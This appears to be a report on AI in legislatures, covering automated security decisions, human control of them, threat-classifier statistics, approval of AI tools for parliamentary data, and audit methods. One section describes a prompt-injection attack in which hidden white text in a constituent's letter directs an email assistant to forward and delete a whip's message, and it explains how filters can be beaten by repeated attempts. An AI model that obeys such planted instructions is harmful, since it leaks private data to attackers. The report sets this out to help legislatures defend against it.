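Frequent mistakes can be acceptable if each one does little harm. Suppose the software isolates 100 laptops a year and is wrong about 95 of them. If each mistake takes someone half an hour to fix, the total is 47.5 hours. The five correct isolations make up for this if they save an average of 9.5 hours of repair work each, which stopping ransomware should easily do. But if the software made the same 95 mistakes with the chamber's network, it could interrupt the house 95 times in a year.

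The limit of ten laptops an hour prevents a faulty update from disconnecting every office, but a fast attack could infect an eleventh laptop while the software waits for permission. A large legislature with an officer on duty all night can use a low limit, but a small one with nobody on duty may need a higher limit or have to pay an outside company to keep watch.

Time limits on automatic security measures also need care. A suspended account could reopen after an hour unless an officer extends the suspension, so that a mistaken suspension doesn't last all weekend. An infected laptop should stay disconnected until somebody has examined it, because reconnecting it automatically would let the attack continue.

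Outside cyber defence, few security decisions must be made so fast that they need to be automated. An attacker's software may work in milliseconds, but a visitor can wait five minutes in the entrance hall, and a confidential paper can wait until Monday. For threats sent by email, the main difficulty is volume rather than speed.

### Finding 50 threats in 100,000 messages

Suppose a legislature's members receive 100,000 messages a year, of which 50 contain real threats. A classifier finds 45 of them and wrongly flags 1,000 harmless messages.

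| | Real threats | Harmless messages | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | 1,000 | 1,045 |
| Not flagged | 5 | 98,950 | 98,955 |
| Total | 50 | 99,950 | 100,000 |

The classifier finds 90% of the threats and wrongly flags only 1% of harmless messages. But only about 4% of its alerts (45 of 1,045) are real, because harmless messages are far more common than threats. A supplier could truthfully advertise that the classifier is right about 99% of messages, but a program that never flagged anything would be right about 99.95% of them and miss every threat.

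At ten minutes each, reviewing the alerts takes about 174 hours a year (1,045 × 10 / 60), or a little over four working weeks for one person. Reading all 100,000 messages would take about 1,667 hours even at one minute each. The classifier is therefore well worth having, as long as people review its alerts. If it acted on them by itself, it could block 1,000 innocent people from writing to their representatives, or send police to their homes.

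The reviewer will see about 22 false alarms for each real threat, which makes it tempting to dismiss alerts after a glance. If the reviewer dismisses 10% of the real threats that the classifier flagged, that is four or five missed threats on top of the five that the classifier missed, or nearly a fifth of all threats.

Suppose the legislature makes the classifier more sensitive, and the classifier then finds 48 threats but wrongly flags 5,000 messages. Review would take about 841 hours, adding about 222 hours of work for each of the three extra threats. The extra work may be worthwhile if it stops an attack on a member. But fewer than 1% of the alerts would now be real, and a bored reviewer could easily miss more than three threats.

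Checking a random sample of unflagged messages is a poor way to find the five missed threats, because a sample of 1,000 has only about a 5% chance of containing at least one. It is better to rely on the staff who open the mail. The Speaker's Conference recommended that MPs and their staff report to the police any incident that strikes them as abusive or intimidatory, rather than judge which ones deserve a report. A classifier shouldn't replace that rule. Staff may report less if they think the software has already checked the inbox, and a filter that moves abusive mail to a folder nobody opens would also hide the threats. A warning banner is safer in this respect because the message stays in view.

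The Senate's post office screens a large volume of paper mail to find a few items that need a police review. In the 2025 fiscal year it processed more than 4.1 million pieces of US Postal Service mail, Hemingway reported. Mail specialists identified 3,823 that needed a supervisor's inspection and 25 that needed a review by the Capitol Police, or about one for every 150 that went to a supervisor. These figures can't show whether the post office performs better than the imaginary classifier, because physical mail can contain dangerous substances as well as threatening words, and an item that needs a police review may turn out to be harmless. They also don't show how many dangerous items the post office missed.

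Email threats might also rise quickly. If alerts grew by 58%, as the Capitol Police's cases did in 2025, the 174 hours would increase to about 275. A legislature that budgeted for only 174 would have to hire someone, let alerts wait or cut the time spent on each to about six minutes.

### What makes human control real

A person controls a security decision only if they have enough time to consider it, information that doesn't come from the AI system, and the authority to refuse. They should also record their reasons so that others can check whether the person was really in control.

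Suppose an officer approves 40 account suspensions in two minutes, or one every three seconds. The log records a human approval for each, but the officer can't have checked the login history or phoned the account holders. The software made these decisions, and the legislature should describe the arrangement as human-on-the-loop at best. That might be acceptable for researchers' accounts under an authorisation like the one for laptops. For members' accounts it would be a serious failure, because anyone reading the log would wrongly believe that a person had considered whether to exclude the members.

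A person can make a well-founded decision quickly. An officer who sees smoke filling the chamber can order an evacuation in three seconds with excellent grounds, because the officer has seen the smoke directly and further checking would only add danger. Whether the person could have learned, in the time available, that the software was wrong is a better test than how many seconds the decision took.

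Slow decisions can fail that test too. Suppose an AI tool reports that a man who wants to attend a hearing was convicted of assault. An officer spends 20 minutes on the file, consults a colleague, refuses entry and writes down the reason. But the conviction belongs to another man with the same name. The officer had time and authority and kept a record, but every fact in the file came from the tool. Police commanders made a similar mistake in the Maccabi Tel Aviv case.

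The remedy is to check the fact the decision depends on against a source that the AI system didn't produce. Here that source is the court record, with a date of birth. Asking a second chatbot isn't enough if it reads the same mistaken web page. An officer who can't check in time could let the man in with an escort, which protects the hearing without treating an unverified claim as true.

Staff need the authority to overrule software in practice as well as on paper. Some managers at Poland's employment service discouraged staff from overriding its algorithm. Security officers have a further strong reason to agree with software when it recommends caution. An officer who dismisses an alert before an attack will be asked why, but few people will hear about a harmless visitor turned away because of a false alert. Managers can reduce that pressure by reviewing wrongful refusals of entry as seriously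 as missed threats.

The share of alerts that officers reject can show whether they are upholding too many. In the example of the 100,000 messages, only 45 of the 1,045 alerts are real, so a careful reviewer would dismiss about 96% of them. A reviewer who upheld 500 would be wrong about at least 455. But a high rejection rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careful, because someone who dismissed every alert would also have one.

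Experiments from 2025 and 2026 suggest that having a person make the decision gives only partial protection. Wrong AI advice misled even people who were paid for correct answers and doctors who were trained to evaluate the advice. Independent information about the advice helped doctors somewhat.

None of these experiments tested security officers. Officers' training may make them more sceptical than doctors, but fear of missing an attack could make them less willing to reject an alert. The results are a good reason not to treat human approval as a complete safeguard, but they are much weaker evidence of how many false alerts an officer at a parliament's entrance would accept.

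A record of reasons can be short, but it should include what the software reported, what the officer checked, what the officer decided and why, with the time of each step. The officer should give a reason that another officer can verify, such as "Passport shows a different date of birth from the court record", rather than just writing "AI alert confirmed". These entries would fit naturally in the Capitol Police's new case management system, which Sullivan described as a single system of record for threat cases.

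Much of this record will have to stay confidential because it could reveal how to get past the checks. A small cross-party group of members could inspect it for the chamber, seeing individual cases as well as totals. The group would need to see cases in which officers accepted an alert, since those include any members, visitors or constituents whom the software wrongly singled out. The people affected should also be able to ask for a review, though police may need to delay notifying a suspect while an investigation continues.

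## Deciding which AI tools may handle a legislature's data

Approving an AI tool is also a security decision, and it can undermine later ones. If an AI assistant has already sent a confidential paper to a supplier's server, an officer's refusal to release the paper does little to protect it. The European Parliament and the US House of Representatives have both blocked AI tools over this risk, and have since looked for tools they can offer staff on safer terms.

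### What to find out before approval

A legislature needs answers to six questions before it lets an AI tool handle its data. The supplier can answer most of them, but the IT department should test the answers where it can. For example, it can have the tool summarise an invented letter and check whether the device contacts an outside server.

| Question | What to ask for | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
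| What data leaves the device? | A list of everything the tool sends | A "summarise" button sends the whole email to a server |
| Where does the supplier store it? | Data centres, subcontractors and deletion times | A deleted chat survives in a backup |
| Which country's authorities can demand it? | The laws that bind the supplier and its parent company | A European data centre has an American owner |
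| Does anyone train models on it? | A contract that forbids this | The ban covers paid accounts but not free ones |
| What can the tool read? | A list of mailboxes, folders and databases | It finds a folder that somebody shared by mistake |
| What can it do unasked? | A list of actions and who approves each | An update lets it send email |

A US court can order an American supplier to hand over data it controls abroad, even if the supplier has promised a European parliament that the data will stay in Frankfurt. Encrypting stored files doesn't solve this, because a model normally has to work on readable text, which the company running the model can usually read too.

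Some government demands for user data don't involve a judge. Computing's *European Parliament switches off AI features over data fears* reports that the US Department of Homeland Security sent hundreds of subpoenas for information about people who had criticised the Trump administration. Meta, Google and Reddit reportedly complied in several cases without a court order. The article doesn't mention AI chats among the information handed over, but a member's chat history could reveal which constituents had complained about a government.

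A promise not to train models on a legislature's data is also different from a promise to delete it. The Smithsonian Institution, which a House committee oversees, gives its staff a chat tool that keeps no information and whose inputs are not used to train language models, according to the Committee on House Administration's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy & Implementation* (2023), a series of reports that ran until the end of 2024.

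### Why assistants that can act carry more risk

Suppose a stranger emails a member a letter about bus services. Below the signature, in white text on a white background, the stranger has added instructions to find the latest email from the party's chief whip, forward it to an outside address and delete both messages. The member can't see this text, but an AI assistant can read it. The assistant's language model receives the member's request and the letter as one stream of text, and it can't reliably distinguish instructions it should follow from material it should only read.

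If the member pastes the letter into a chatbot that only answers questions, the likely damage is a strange or misleading summary, because the chatbot can't access or forward the whip's email. An assistant that can read the mailbox and send messages could carry out all three steps before the member has opened the letter.

Text from outsiders can contain hidden instructions that make an AI assistant leak private information. This attack works only if the assistant reads such text, has access to private information and can send information out. Taking away any one of these abilities stops it. For example, an assistant could sort incoming mail without access to other files, or search the whole mailbox but leave the sending to the user. Asking the user to approve each outgoing message also helps, as long as the user checks the recipient's address each time and doesn't approve many messages in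 a row. A tool that can search a mailbox but only answer questions still carries some risk, because hidden text could make it put private information into a web link, and clicking the link would send that information out.

Filters can catch many hidden instructions, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 99% of attempts and each attempt is independent, someone who sends 300 emails has about a 95% chance of getting at least one through:

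1 − 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95.

Legislatures are unusually easy to attack this way because members publish their addresses and expect letters from strangers.

### The European Parliament's switch-off

On 16 February 2026 the European Parliament emailed its members to say it had disabled built-in AI features on work devices. The Next Web's *The European Parliament pulls back AI from its own devices* (2026) lists writing assistants, virtual assistants and tools that summarise text or web pages. Email, calendars and other everyday applications kept working. Politico's account of the email, quoted in beSpacific's *EU Parliament blocks AI tools over cyber, privacy fears*, mentions only tablets, but other outlets also mention phones or laptops. The Parliament declined to name the manufacturers or operating systems.

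The Parliament's technical support desk said that some features used cloud services for "tasks that could be handled locally", and that it was still assessing how much data suppliers received. It thought it safer to keep the features off until it knew. The Parliament did not report a leak. Computing described the measure as temporary, pending an assessment of what the features share and whether the devices could do all the processing themselves.

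The email also advised members to check the AI settings on their personal phones and not to expose work documents to tools that scan content. This was probably the weakest part of the measure. A member who could no longer use the summary button on an official tablet could paste a work email into a chatbot on a private phone, where the Parliament has no control over what happens to it.

By July, committee chairs were complaining that members and assistants relied on AI to draft amendments, some of which cited nonexistent laws. The February measure didn't cover public chatbots, so it neither caused nor could have prevented this. Stanciuc (2026), in *European Parliament builds its own AI platform for MEPs*, reports that the Parliament was testing an official alternative, the EPGenAI Hub, and hoped to start introducing it in September.

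The Hub is an example of a parliament running some of its AI models on its own servers. According to *Evropski poslanci bodo začeli uporabljati umetno inteligenco*, an article in the Slovenian technology magazine Monitor, the test version included Llama, GPT-OSS and Mistral Small, which other organisations can download and run. The Hub reached ChatGPT and Claude Sonnet through outside connections. TechRadar's *‘Parliament has not been immune to AI slop’* (2026) also describes a mix of the Parliament's own infrastructure and external hosting.

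The Parliament was still developing the Hub in November, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Le Parlement européen met en garde contre les dérives de l'IA*. It plans to use this in-house service for its most sensitive work and keep using commercial tools for the rest. Stanciuc (2026), in *Roberta Metsola warns MEPs that AI cannot replace debate in EU lawmaking*, lists Llama among the commercial tools for less sensitive tasks, whereas Monitor lists it among the open models. This discrepancy matters to anyone deciding whether to upload a confidential file to Llama. Stanciuc also lists the February switch-off as one of the Parliament's current limits on AI, so the "temporary" measure had probably lasted more than eight months by then.

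Control over data doesn't guarantee accurate answers. When the European Parliament chose Claude in 2024 to answer the public's questions about its historical archive, it didn't want anyone to be able to collect or extract data "for other purposes", as it told Euronews (2024). That condition was reasonable, but the archive's main risk was a wrong answer. *How not to deploy generative AI* (2025), by the Irish civil liberties group ICCL, found that the system couldn't accurately name the first president of the European Commission.

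### From bans to licences in Congress

The US House began restricting chatbots in June 2023. It banned the free version of ChatGPT and allowed the paid version, ChatGPT Plus, for research and evaluation. About 200 staff received licences in return for reporting how they used it.

On 29 March 2024 the House removed Microsoft's Copilot from its Windows computers and blocked it, as Bloomberg Government's *Microsoft Copilot Use Banned in House Amid AI Data Concerns* (2024) reported. In a notice quoted by GZERO Media's *Congress keeps it old school*, the Chief Administrative Officer cited the risk of "leaking House data to non-House approved cloud services". The ban applied to the commercial version, and a government version was still under review.

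Offices could still use ChatGPT Plus, which also sends prompts to a company's servers. This looks inconsistent, although the House had examined that product and set limits on it. A month earlier, the Chief Administrative Officer had stopped paying for ChatGPT Plus, partly in the hope that more people would use it if they no longer had to report to the officer. The Committee on House Administration doesn't mention a replacement for those reports, so the House may have known less about how staff used the tool while encouraging them to use it more.

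Technical staff started testing Copilot again in June 2025, and in September the Speaker announced its return. Up to 6,000 one-year licences came with "heightened legal and data protections", according to Axios' *Microsoft Copilot AI lands in the House* (2025). The House planned to give most users a chatbot and to offer a limited number of staff in each office a version that can connect to their email and files. Limiting the number is sensible, but whose mailbox the assistant can read matters more, because one licence for a chief of staff could expose more than five licences for staff who answer routine letters.

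The Senate took a similar path. In 2023 it allowed ChatGPT and two other chatbots only for research and evaluation or with non-sensitive data. In March 2026 its chief information officer approved Microsoft Copilot Chat, Google's Gemini Chat and ChatGPT Enterprise for official Senate data. These were the first such approvals under the Senate's October 2025 framework, according to FedScoop's *ChatGPT, Gemini, Copilot approved for use with Senate data*. All employees can use Copilot Chat, and each can have a free licence for one of the other two.

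According to the memo, which 404 Media published in full in *Here's the Memo Approving Gemini, ChatGPT, and Copilot*, Copilot Chat runs in Microsoft's cloud for governments and can use Senate data only if a user includes it in a prompt. It doesn't search email, shared folders or internal drives by itself. These limits make the hidden-text attack much harder, but they don't stop an aide from pasting in a confidential file. The memo gives no comparable assurances about Gemini or ChatGPT and refers staff to the Senate's unpublished AI policy and their own office's rules.

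WDBO's *ChatGPT, other chatbots approved for official use in the Senate* noted that the memo did not authorise Claude, whose developer, Anthropic, was in a dispute with the Trump administration. The two may be unrelated. But when a legislature publishes its reasons for accepting or rejecting a tool, it is easier to rule out the suspicion that the executive is choosing the legislature's suppliers.

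### Block, approve or host

| | Block until proven safe | Approve with limits | Host in-house |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Strong on official devices, weak if staff move to private ones | Depends on the contract, the settings and users' care | Keeps data from suppliers, if the legislature can secure its own servers |
| Cost | Little money, but lost staff time | Licences, reviews and training | High, even with few users |
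| Unapproved tools | Strongest temptation | Weaker if approved tools are good and easy to get | Weaker if in-house models are good enough |
| Foreign supplier | No dependence for AI | High dependence | Less dependence, but still a need for chips and new models |

Blocking works best for features that staff didn't request and the IT department doesn't yet understand, as at the European Parliament in February. It is a poor permanent policy because staff may move confidential work to personal accounts. If a tenth of them do, the legislature may have less confidentiality than it would under a decent contract with an AI provider, and it will struggle to detect the problem.

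Approval with limits is the easiest policy to put in place, but it is also the easiest to weaken because it depends on the supplier keeping its promises and on users remembering which files they can upload. Introductory prices can also be misleading. FedScoop reported that several AI companies were offering federal agencies a year's access for a dollar or less, though it was unclear whether Congress had similar deals. A legislature that accepts such an offer should budget for the normal price, because its staff will have built their work around the tool by the second year.

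In-house hosting has high fixed costs. The Congressional Research Service requested $1.6 million a year for specialists and a confidential model, which gives a rough idea of the scale. If a commercial licence costs $360 per user a year, a parliament with 300 users would pay $108,000 a year for licences. An in-house service at $1.6 million would cost it about $5,300 per user. The two options would cost the same at about 4,400 users. Small parliaments could share a service among themselves, which would protect their independence better than using one run by a ministry.

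A model's American origin, which Monitor stressed in its headline about the European Parliament's plan to use American AI, matters less than it seems if the model runs on the Parliament's own servers. Meta doesn't receive the prompts that users type into a parliament's own copy of Llama, so nobody can order Meta to hand them over, and the copy keeps working if Meta withdraws the model. The Parliament would still depend on foreign companies for better models later. With ChatGPT or Claude over an outside connection, the supplier handles the prompts and can end the service, even if users open the tool through the Parliament's own website.

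Most legislatures would do best to use a combination of AI tools, chosen according to how sensitive the data is. Staff could use any approved tool for a published bill and a tool under a strict contract for an unpublished committee draft. A whistleblower's letter or a member's security plan should go only to an in-house model, or to no AI at all. The European Parliament is moving towards this arrangement, but listing local and outside models on the same menu makes it easy to choose the wrong one. The software should default to a local model and warn users before sending data to an outside one.

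### Who decides, and how members can appeal

The IT security team should be able to block a tool immediately, because data may already be leaking, but it shouldn't be able to keep the block in place indefinitely. A block could expire after 60 days unless a cross-party committee extends it and gives reasons, keeping details confidential where necessary. The same committee should approve any tool that can read members' mail or act for them. For lower-risk tools, a senior official could decide on the advice of the security and data protection teams. The same two teams at the European Parliament recommended its switch-off of AI features, according to CADE's *European Parliament disables AI features on lawmakers’ tablets over data security concerns*.

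The size of a contract is a poor guide to who should approve an AI tool, because price doesn't show how sensitive the tool's data will be. The *Amendments to Senate Procurement Regulations*, published in the Congressional Record and in force since 19 May 2026, let the Sergeant at Arms or the Secretary of the Senate approve initial contracts of up to $500,000. That may be convenient for buying equipment, but Copilot Chat is free for Senate staff and can receive any confidential paper they paste into it.

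Rules for a legislature's staff may not bind its members. The European Parliament's administration is preparing rules on being open about AI use, keeping sensitive files out of public tools and checking work before it goes out. Stanciuc reports that making these rules binding on members may require changing the Parliament's rules of procedure, and that such a change would go through its constitutional affairs committee.

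A member whose request is refused should get written reasons and an answer to any appeal within weeks. At the December 2025 House hearing, Aubrey Wilson of the POPVOX Foundation criticised authorisations that take a year when members serve two-year terms. Bice asked whether rejected suppliers could find out why they were rejected. Ken Ward, who leads the House's digital service, promised more information about the process for suppliers and staff but did not say that rejected suppliers would get reasons.

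On appeal, members should have more freedom to take risks with their own data than with other people's. A member may reasonably put their own draft speeches into an unapproved chatbot, but can't consent on behalf of a constituent who wrote about an illness or a colleague who shared a confidential memo. Ward's proposal for a House-controlled store of constituent data would help enforce this distinction. Each member could authorise suppliers to use their office's data, and the House could set different access rules for different parts of it. As another compromise, Beth Noveck suggested testing tools on public comments in an environment with no connection to internal systems.

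Representative Jennifer Wexton, whose illness had affected her speech, relied on text-to-speech software to address the House, and in July 2024 she announced that she was using an AI model of her earlier voice. A general block on AI features could silence a member in her position, so an official should be able to grant an exception on the day the member appeals.

### When to review a tool again

An approval covers a product as it worked when it was approved. The House reviews its AI policy annually, and the renewal of its one-year Copilot licences is another natural time for a review. Its contracts for the software that manages constituents' messages typically last six years, with a review every two. Two years is too long to wait when a supplier can add an AI assistant in an overnight update.

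A legislature should review an AI tool again whenever the tool gains new powers to read files or send messages, or when its model, owner, storage location or terms on keeping data change. It should also review the tool after a leak, a successful hidden-text attack or a foreign government's demand for data. The contract should require the supplier to disclose such demands whenever the law allows.

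The House began building AI questions into its purchasing forms in the spring of 2024, and the Library of Congress changed its procedures to record AI in the ordinary commercial software it buys. These measures help at the time of purchase, but contracts have to deal with later updates. A contract could require a month's notice of any new AI feature and require that the feature be off by default, so that staff can keep using the approved version during the review. Before signing, the legislature should ask whether the supplier can separate new features from the rest of the product. If the supplier can't, the legislature may have to accept an unreviewed AI assistant or lose its email.

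## How to audit a legislature's use of AI

An audit is an independent examination that ends in an opinion. In a rules audit, the auditor checks policies and responsibilities, such as who approved a summary tool and who can withdraw it. In a system audit, the auditor tests the tool, for instance by running it on 100 old bills and counting the errors. In a use audit, the auditor tests whether people notice when the tool is wrong.

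A legislature can do well in one of these and badly in another. It might have a thorough policy and a tool that summarizes 98% of bills correctly, while its clerks approve every summary unread. The DRCF, a forum of four British digital regulators, describes audits that range from checking governance documents to testing an algorithm's outputs and inspecting its inner workings. These cover rules and systems but not use. A legislature usually buys its models and can't change them, but it can change how staff check the output, so it probably has most to learn from a use audit.

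### The frameworks and what they leave out

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits US federal agencies for Congress, published an AI framework in June 2021. That edition still appears current, since GAO's *AI Strategy*, issued in August 2026, links to it. The framework has 31 practices under four headings: governance, data, performance and monitoring. For each practice, GAO lists questions to consider and evidence to collect.

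GAO gives its strongest guidance on testing systems. It tells auditors to run test cases through a model to measure its accuracy, and to match the frequency of monitoring to the tool. A phishing detector needs frequent checks because criminals change their tactics, while a program that recognises objects in images needs them less often.

GAO tells auditors to assess human supervision by collecting procedures and workload assessments, reviewing test results, and interviewing developers, managers and test users. A workload assessment could show that a clerk has forty summaries to approve by the end of the day. But none of these steps measures how many wrong outputs the clerk catches. The framework also predates ChatGPT, and several of its practices concern the data that developers used to build a model, which a legislature using a commercial chatbot normally can't see.

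The IPU's three models of supervision lack a useful term from GAO, "human-out-of-the-loop", which describes an arrangement where the system acts and nobody can override it. An auditor should consider that label for security software that disconnects laptops at night when no officer is on duty, even if the legislature calls the arrangement "human-on-the-loop".

The national audit offices of Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom wrote a joint guide, *Auditing machine learning algorithms*, in 2020 and updated it in 2023. *Framework for the assessment of responsible AI*, which gives these dates, explains how Riksrevisjonen, Norway's audit office, combined the guide with a Dutch framework to examine four AI systems in government. Its questions about suppliers and logs suit a legislature well. For example, auditors ask whether the contract for a purchased system provides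 for enough logging and how the organisation monitors the logs.

Other questions, such as how developers chose a model's settings and training data, make more sense for an organisation that builds its own models. The Norwegian auditors also ask whether anyone monitors a model's output, but not how many wrong outputs staff accept. *Development of effective methods and tools for the auditing AI algorithms* (2025) identifies a gap in existing AI audit processes and proposes a framework for national audit offices that covers generative AI.

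The IPU published its risk questionnaires with its guidelines in December 2024. *Risk management* contains one for authorising a project, one for developing it and one for running it. Some of the questions are quite specific, such as which hallucinations a generative AI project should avoid and whether there is a plan for going back to the previous system. But the managers and IT staff responsible for a project answer the questions, so an auditor can use the completed forms as evidence, but they are not an audit. The questionnaires also contain no sampling method, error rate or test of reviewers.

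The newest framework is Williamson's (2025) *Maturity Framework for AI in Parliaments*, which IPU (2025) released in November 2025. It describes six levels, from informal use without rules (level 0) to global leadership (level 5). A parliament can rate itself separately on governance, technical capability, organisational capability and democratic impact. Williamson states that the framework is not a formal assessment tool. His sample metrics include the number of AI applications in operation, system reliability and staff scores on AI literacy, but not the share of errors that reviewers catch.

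The framework can still reveal gaps. Spain's Senate applied it and found that its governance lagged behind its technology and that it lacked measurable performance indicators, according to IPU's *Transforming Parliaments webinar series* (2026). The Dutch Senate found it had done more than it thought.

Williamson doesn't recommend developing the capacity to audit algorithms until level 3, when a parliament is already deploying AI systematically. In a poll of the more than 180 webinar participants, about a third of respondents put their parliament at each of levels 0, 1 and 2. Most parliaments would therefore have to wait years for an audit if they followed the levels in order. It seems better to audit earlier, because a parliament at level 1 can compare 60 summaries with the original bills without special software, and the result would help it decide whether to deploy the tool more widely.

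### Seven steps and the records they need

An auditor can check source integrity, overreliance and human control of security decisions in seven steps if staff have kept the right records. None of the frameworks provides a complete test of all three.

| Step | Records needed |
|---|---|
| Inventory the tools | Each tool's owner, purpose, supplier, model version, data access and date of last change |
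| Trace sampled outputs | The tool's draft, the text that staff sent out, and the exact source files |
| Reconcile document counts | A numbered list of documents received, with page counts, and the tool's processing log |
| Check citations | A link to or copy of every source cited |
| Run a seeded-error test | A sealed list of planted errors and the reviewers' corrections |
| Review overrides | Who accepted, changed or rejected each output, when and why |
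| Review security approvals | The software's log of its actions and the officers' own record of their decisions |

An audit starts with an inventory of the AI tools in use, because an auditor can't sample the output of a tool that nobody has listed. Purchase records will miss some tools because suppliers add AI to software that a legislature already owns, and staff use chatbots on personal accounts. The auditor could compare the inventory with network traffic and expense claims, then survey staff anonymously about what they use. Inventories also go out of date. GAO told a congressional subcommittee that the Department of Veterans Affairs had still not carried out a recommendation to update its inventory.

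A good inventory can also reveal security tools that officials don't mention. In 2026, the chief of the US Capitol Police described the force's new systems without naming any AI tool. But an inventory summary that the Committee on House Administration published in December 2024 lists the force's use of commercial threat analysis tools and of AI for X-ray and video screening.

To trace outputs, the auditor draws a random sample from a list of everything the tool produced. The auditor then compares each claim with the version of the bill the tool received, checks that version against the official one, and looks for important points the summary left out. If nobody kept the source file, the auditor should report the output as untraceable instead of replacing it with an easier one, because outputs with missing records may well be the ones staff handled most carelessly.

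GAO plans to require this kind of record for each of its own AI uses, covering the data sources, the steps that transformed the data and any outside supplier's system involved. Staff must also review AI-generated content before using it in audit work, ground it in verifiable sources and disclose it. But GAO has not yet created the framework for these records, and it rates its data and infrastructure at the lowest of three maturity levels.

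To check document counts, the auditor picks a few committee inquiries and compares the numbered submissions with those the tool processed. The auditor can also run a test batch that includes a handwritten scan, a 90-page report and a file with an annex, and see which pages are missing from the results. To check citations, the auditor opens each source and records whether it supports the claim, doesn't support it or can't be found.

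### What an error-free sample proves

Suppose a research service produced 2,400 AI-assisted summaries last year, and an auditor checks 60 at random and finds no material errors. If 5% of all the summaries were wrong, a sample of 60 would contain no errors only about 4.6% of the time:

0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 0.046.

If an auditor checks 60 summaries and finds no errors, the auditor can be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 5%. Supporting a limit of about 1% takes 300 summaries without an error, because 0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049. When a sample contains no errors, dividing three by the sample size gives the approximate limit. At half an hour per summary, checking 60 takes 30 hours and checking 300 takes 150.

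An error-free sample doesn't show that the tool makes no errors. A tool that gets 2% of summaries wrong has a 30% chance of producing 60 correct ones in a row. A single error in the sample would raise the upper limit on the estimated error rate from about 5% to about 7.7%.

The calculation assumes that the auditor chose the sample at random, recognises every error and decided beforehand what counts as one. If the auditor notices only 80% of errors, the limit rises from 4.9% to about 6.1%. The result applies only to the tool and period sampled, so the auditor needs a new sample when the model changes.

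Combining several tools in one sample can hide a bad one. If the 60 outputs come equally from four tools, each tool has only 15, and even if all 15 are correct, the upper limit on that tool's error rate is about 18%. An auditor with little time should start with the tool whose errors could do the most harm.

The total number of outputs hardly matters if it is large, so a random sample of 60 is about as informative for 24,000 summaries as for 2,400. The same sample is more informative in a very small parliament. If the parliament produced only 80 summaries and all 60 in the sample are correct, the auditor can be 95% confident that no more than two of the 80 are wrong.

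### Planting errors to test reviewers

In a seeded-error test, the auditor plants known errors in AI output and counts how many the reviewers catch. The auditor might change "must" to "may", move a starting date or delete an exemption, then mix the altered summaries into an ordinary day's work. Someone outside the team keeps the list of planted errors and holds the batch back until all of them have been removed, so that no false summary reaches a member. Staff should know that these tests take place but not when they are scheduled.

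Suppose reviewers catch 14 of 20 planted errors, a detection rate of 70%. With so few errors, the true rate is quite uncertain. Wilson's formula, a standard method for small samples, gives a 95% interval of about 48% to 85%.

The same test can give an estimate of the real errors that reviewers missed. Ecologists use similar reasoning when they release tagged fish into a lake and see what share of them turns up in the next catch. If the reviewers also found 21 real errors, and those were 70% of the total, there were about 30:

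21 / 0.70 = 30, and 30 − 21 = 9 still undetected.

| Detection rate | Estimated real errors | Still undetected |
|---|---|---|
| 48% | 44 | 23 |
| 70% | 30 | 9 |
| 85% | 25 | 4 |

The auditor should report the range of roughly four to 23 along with the estimate of nine. Even that range is a little too narrow, because it doesn't account for chance in how many real errors the reviewers found.

The most important assumption is that planted errors are as hard to spot as real ones. It is easy to plant a wrong date and much harder to imitate the omission of an exemption that only a specialist would notice. If the reviewers catch 70% of planted errors but only half of real ones, they caught 21 of 42 real errors and 21 remain. The best source of planted errors is a record of the tool's past mistakes, although it will lack the ones nobody noticed.

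Reviewers must also work as they normally would. If 20 of 40 summaries contain planted errors, reviewers will soon realise that something is wrong and read more carefully. To spread the 20 planted errors over one summary in 20, the auditor needs 400 summaries, which is ten days' work for a clerk who reviews 40 a day. The auditor should also verify the 21 "real" errors and count any correct summaries into which reviewers introduced mistakes.

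A combined score can hide large differences between people. One clerk may have caught all ten planted errors and another only four of ten. With such small numbers, the auditor should check the second clerk's workload before drawing conclusions about the clerk. Repeating the test every quarter makes the team's result more precise. If reviewers catch 56 of 80 planted errors over a year, the detection rate is still 70%, but the interval narrows to about 59% to 79%, if the tool and the team haven't changed much.

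### Reading the logs

An override log shows how often staff changed or rejected AI output, but not whether they were right. The auditor should therefore sample both accepted and rejected outputs and compare them with the sources.

Approval times can also mislead. A clerk who records fifteen approvals in one minute may have read all fifteen items on paper first, so the auditor should ask to see the marked-up copies before deciding.

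For security decisions, the auditor compares the software's log with the officers' records. Suppose the software suspended 212 accounts in a year and officers recorded 200 approvals. The other 12 suspensions need an explanation. If they were researchers' accounts and a manager had authorised automatic suspensions in advance, the auditor checks that the software stayed within the limits of that authorisation. If one was a member's account, the software may have locked out an elected representative without anyone's permission.

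The auditor should also check whether each approval came before the action. If the system suspended an account at 3.02 am and the officer approved the suspension at 3.10 am, the officer reviewed the decision afterwards, so the arrangement was not human-in-the-loop. The auditor should then sample the approvals and ask what the officer checked besides the alert.

Logs are weak evidence if the people under audit can edit them. Riksrevisjonen asks how an organisation manages administrators' accounts, including who approves them and how often someone reviews them. A legislature could send a copy of each day's log to an archive that its security team can read but not change.

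### Who may audit a legislature

A government ministry would be a poor choice of auditor, because it could learn what members were asking the AI about the ministry. A national audit office is usually more independent of ministers, but it has a conflict of interest if parliament sets its budget, because it might hesitate to criticise parliament.

The US House has its own inspector general, whom the Speaker and the majority and minority leaders appoint jointly. The office produces audits, management advice and investigative reports, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Office of the House of Representatives Inspector General*. It refers matters outside its authority to other bodies, such as the House Ethics Committee. With an in-house auditor, a legislature doesn't have to give the executive any access, but the auditor may have to criticise projects of the legislature's own leaders.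 The Speaker personally announced the return of Copilot to the House, for example.

Legislatures could also help audit each other. The Dutch Senate is using the IPU's maturity framework to assess the other chamber of its parliament, with which it is considering working more closely. Two parliaments could trace samples of each other's published summaries back to their sources, since both understand the work and neither has power over the other. They would probably not want to exchange security logs, especially across a border.

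Whoever the auditor is, the legislature can protect its own independence by issuing the invitation itself and setting the scope in writing, preferably through a cross-party committee. The auditor also needs some protection from the legislature, so it should choose the samples and write the conclusions. The committee should be able to correct facts and remove security details, but not findings. Agreeing on a publication date at the start makes it harder for a majority to suppress an embarrassing report.

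### Protecting members' confidential queries

A member might ask an AI tool whether someone who leaves a party can keep a committee seat. If an auditor saw that question, the party's leaders might hear about it before the member had decided anything. Removing members' names may not help, because the subject of a question, such as the closure of a particular harbour, could reveal who asked it.

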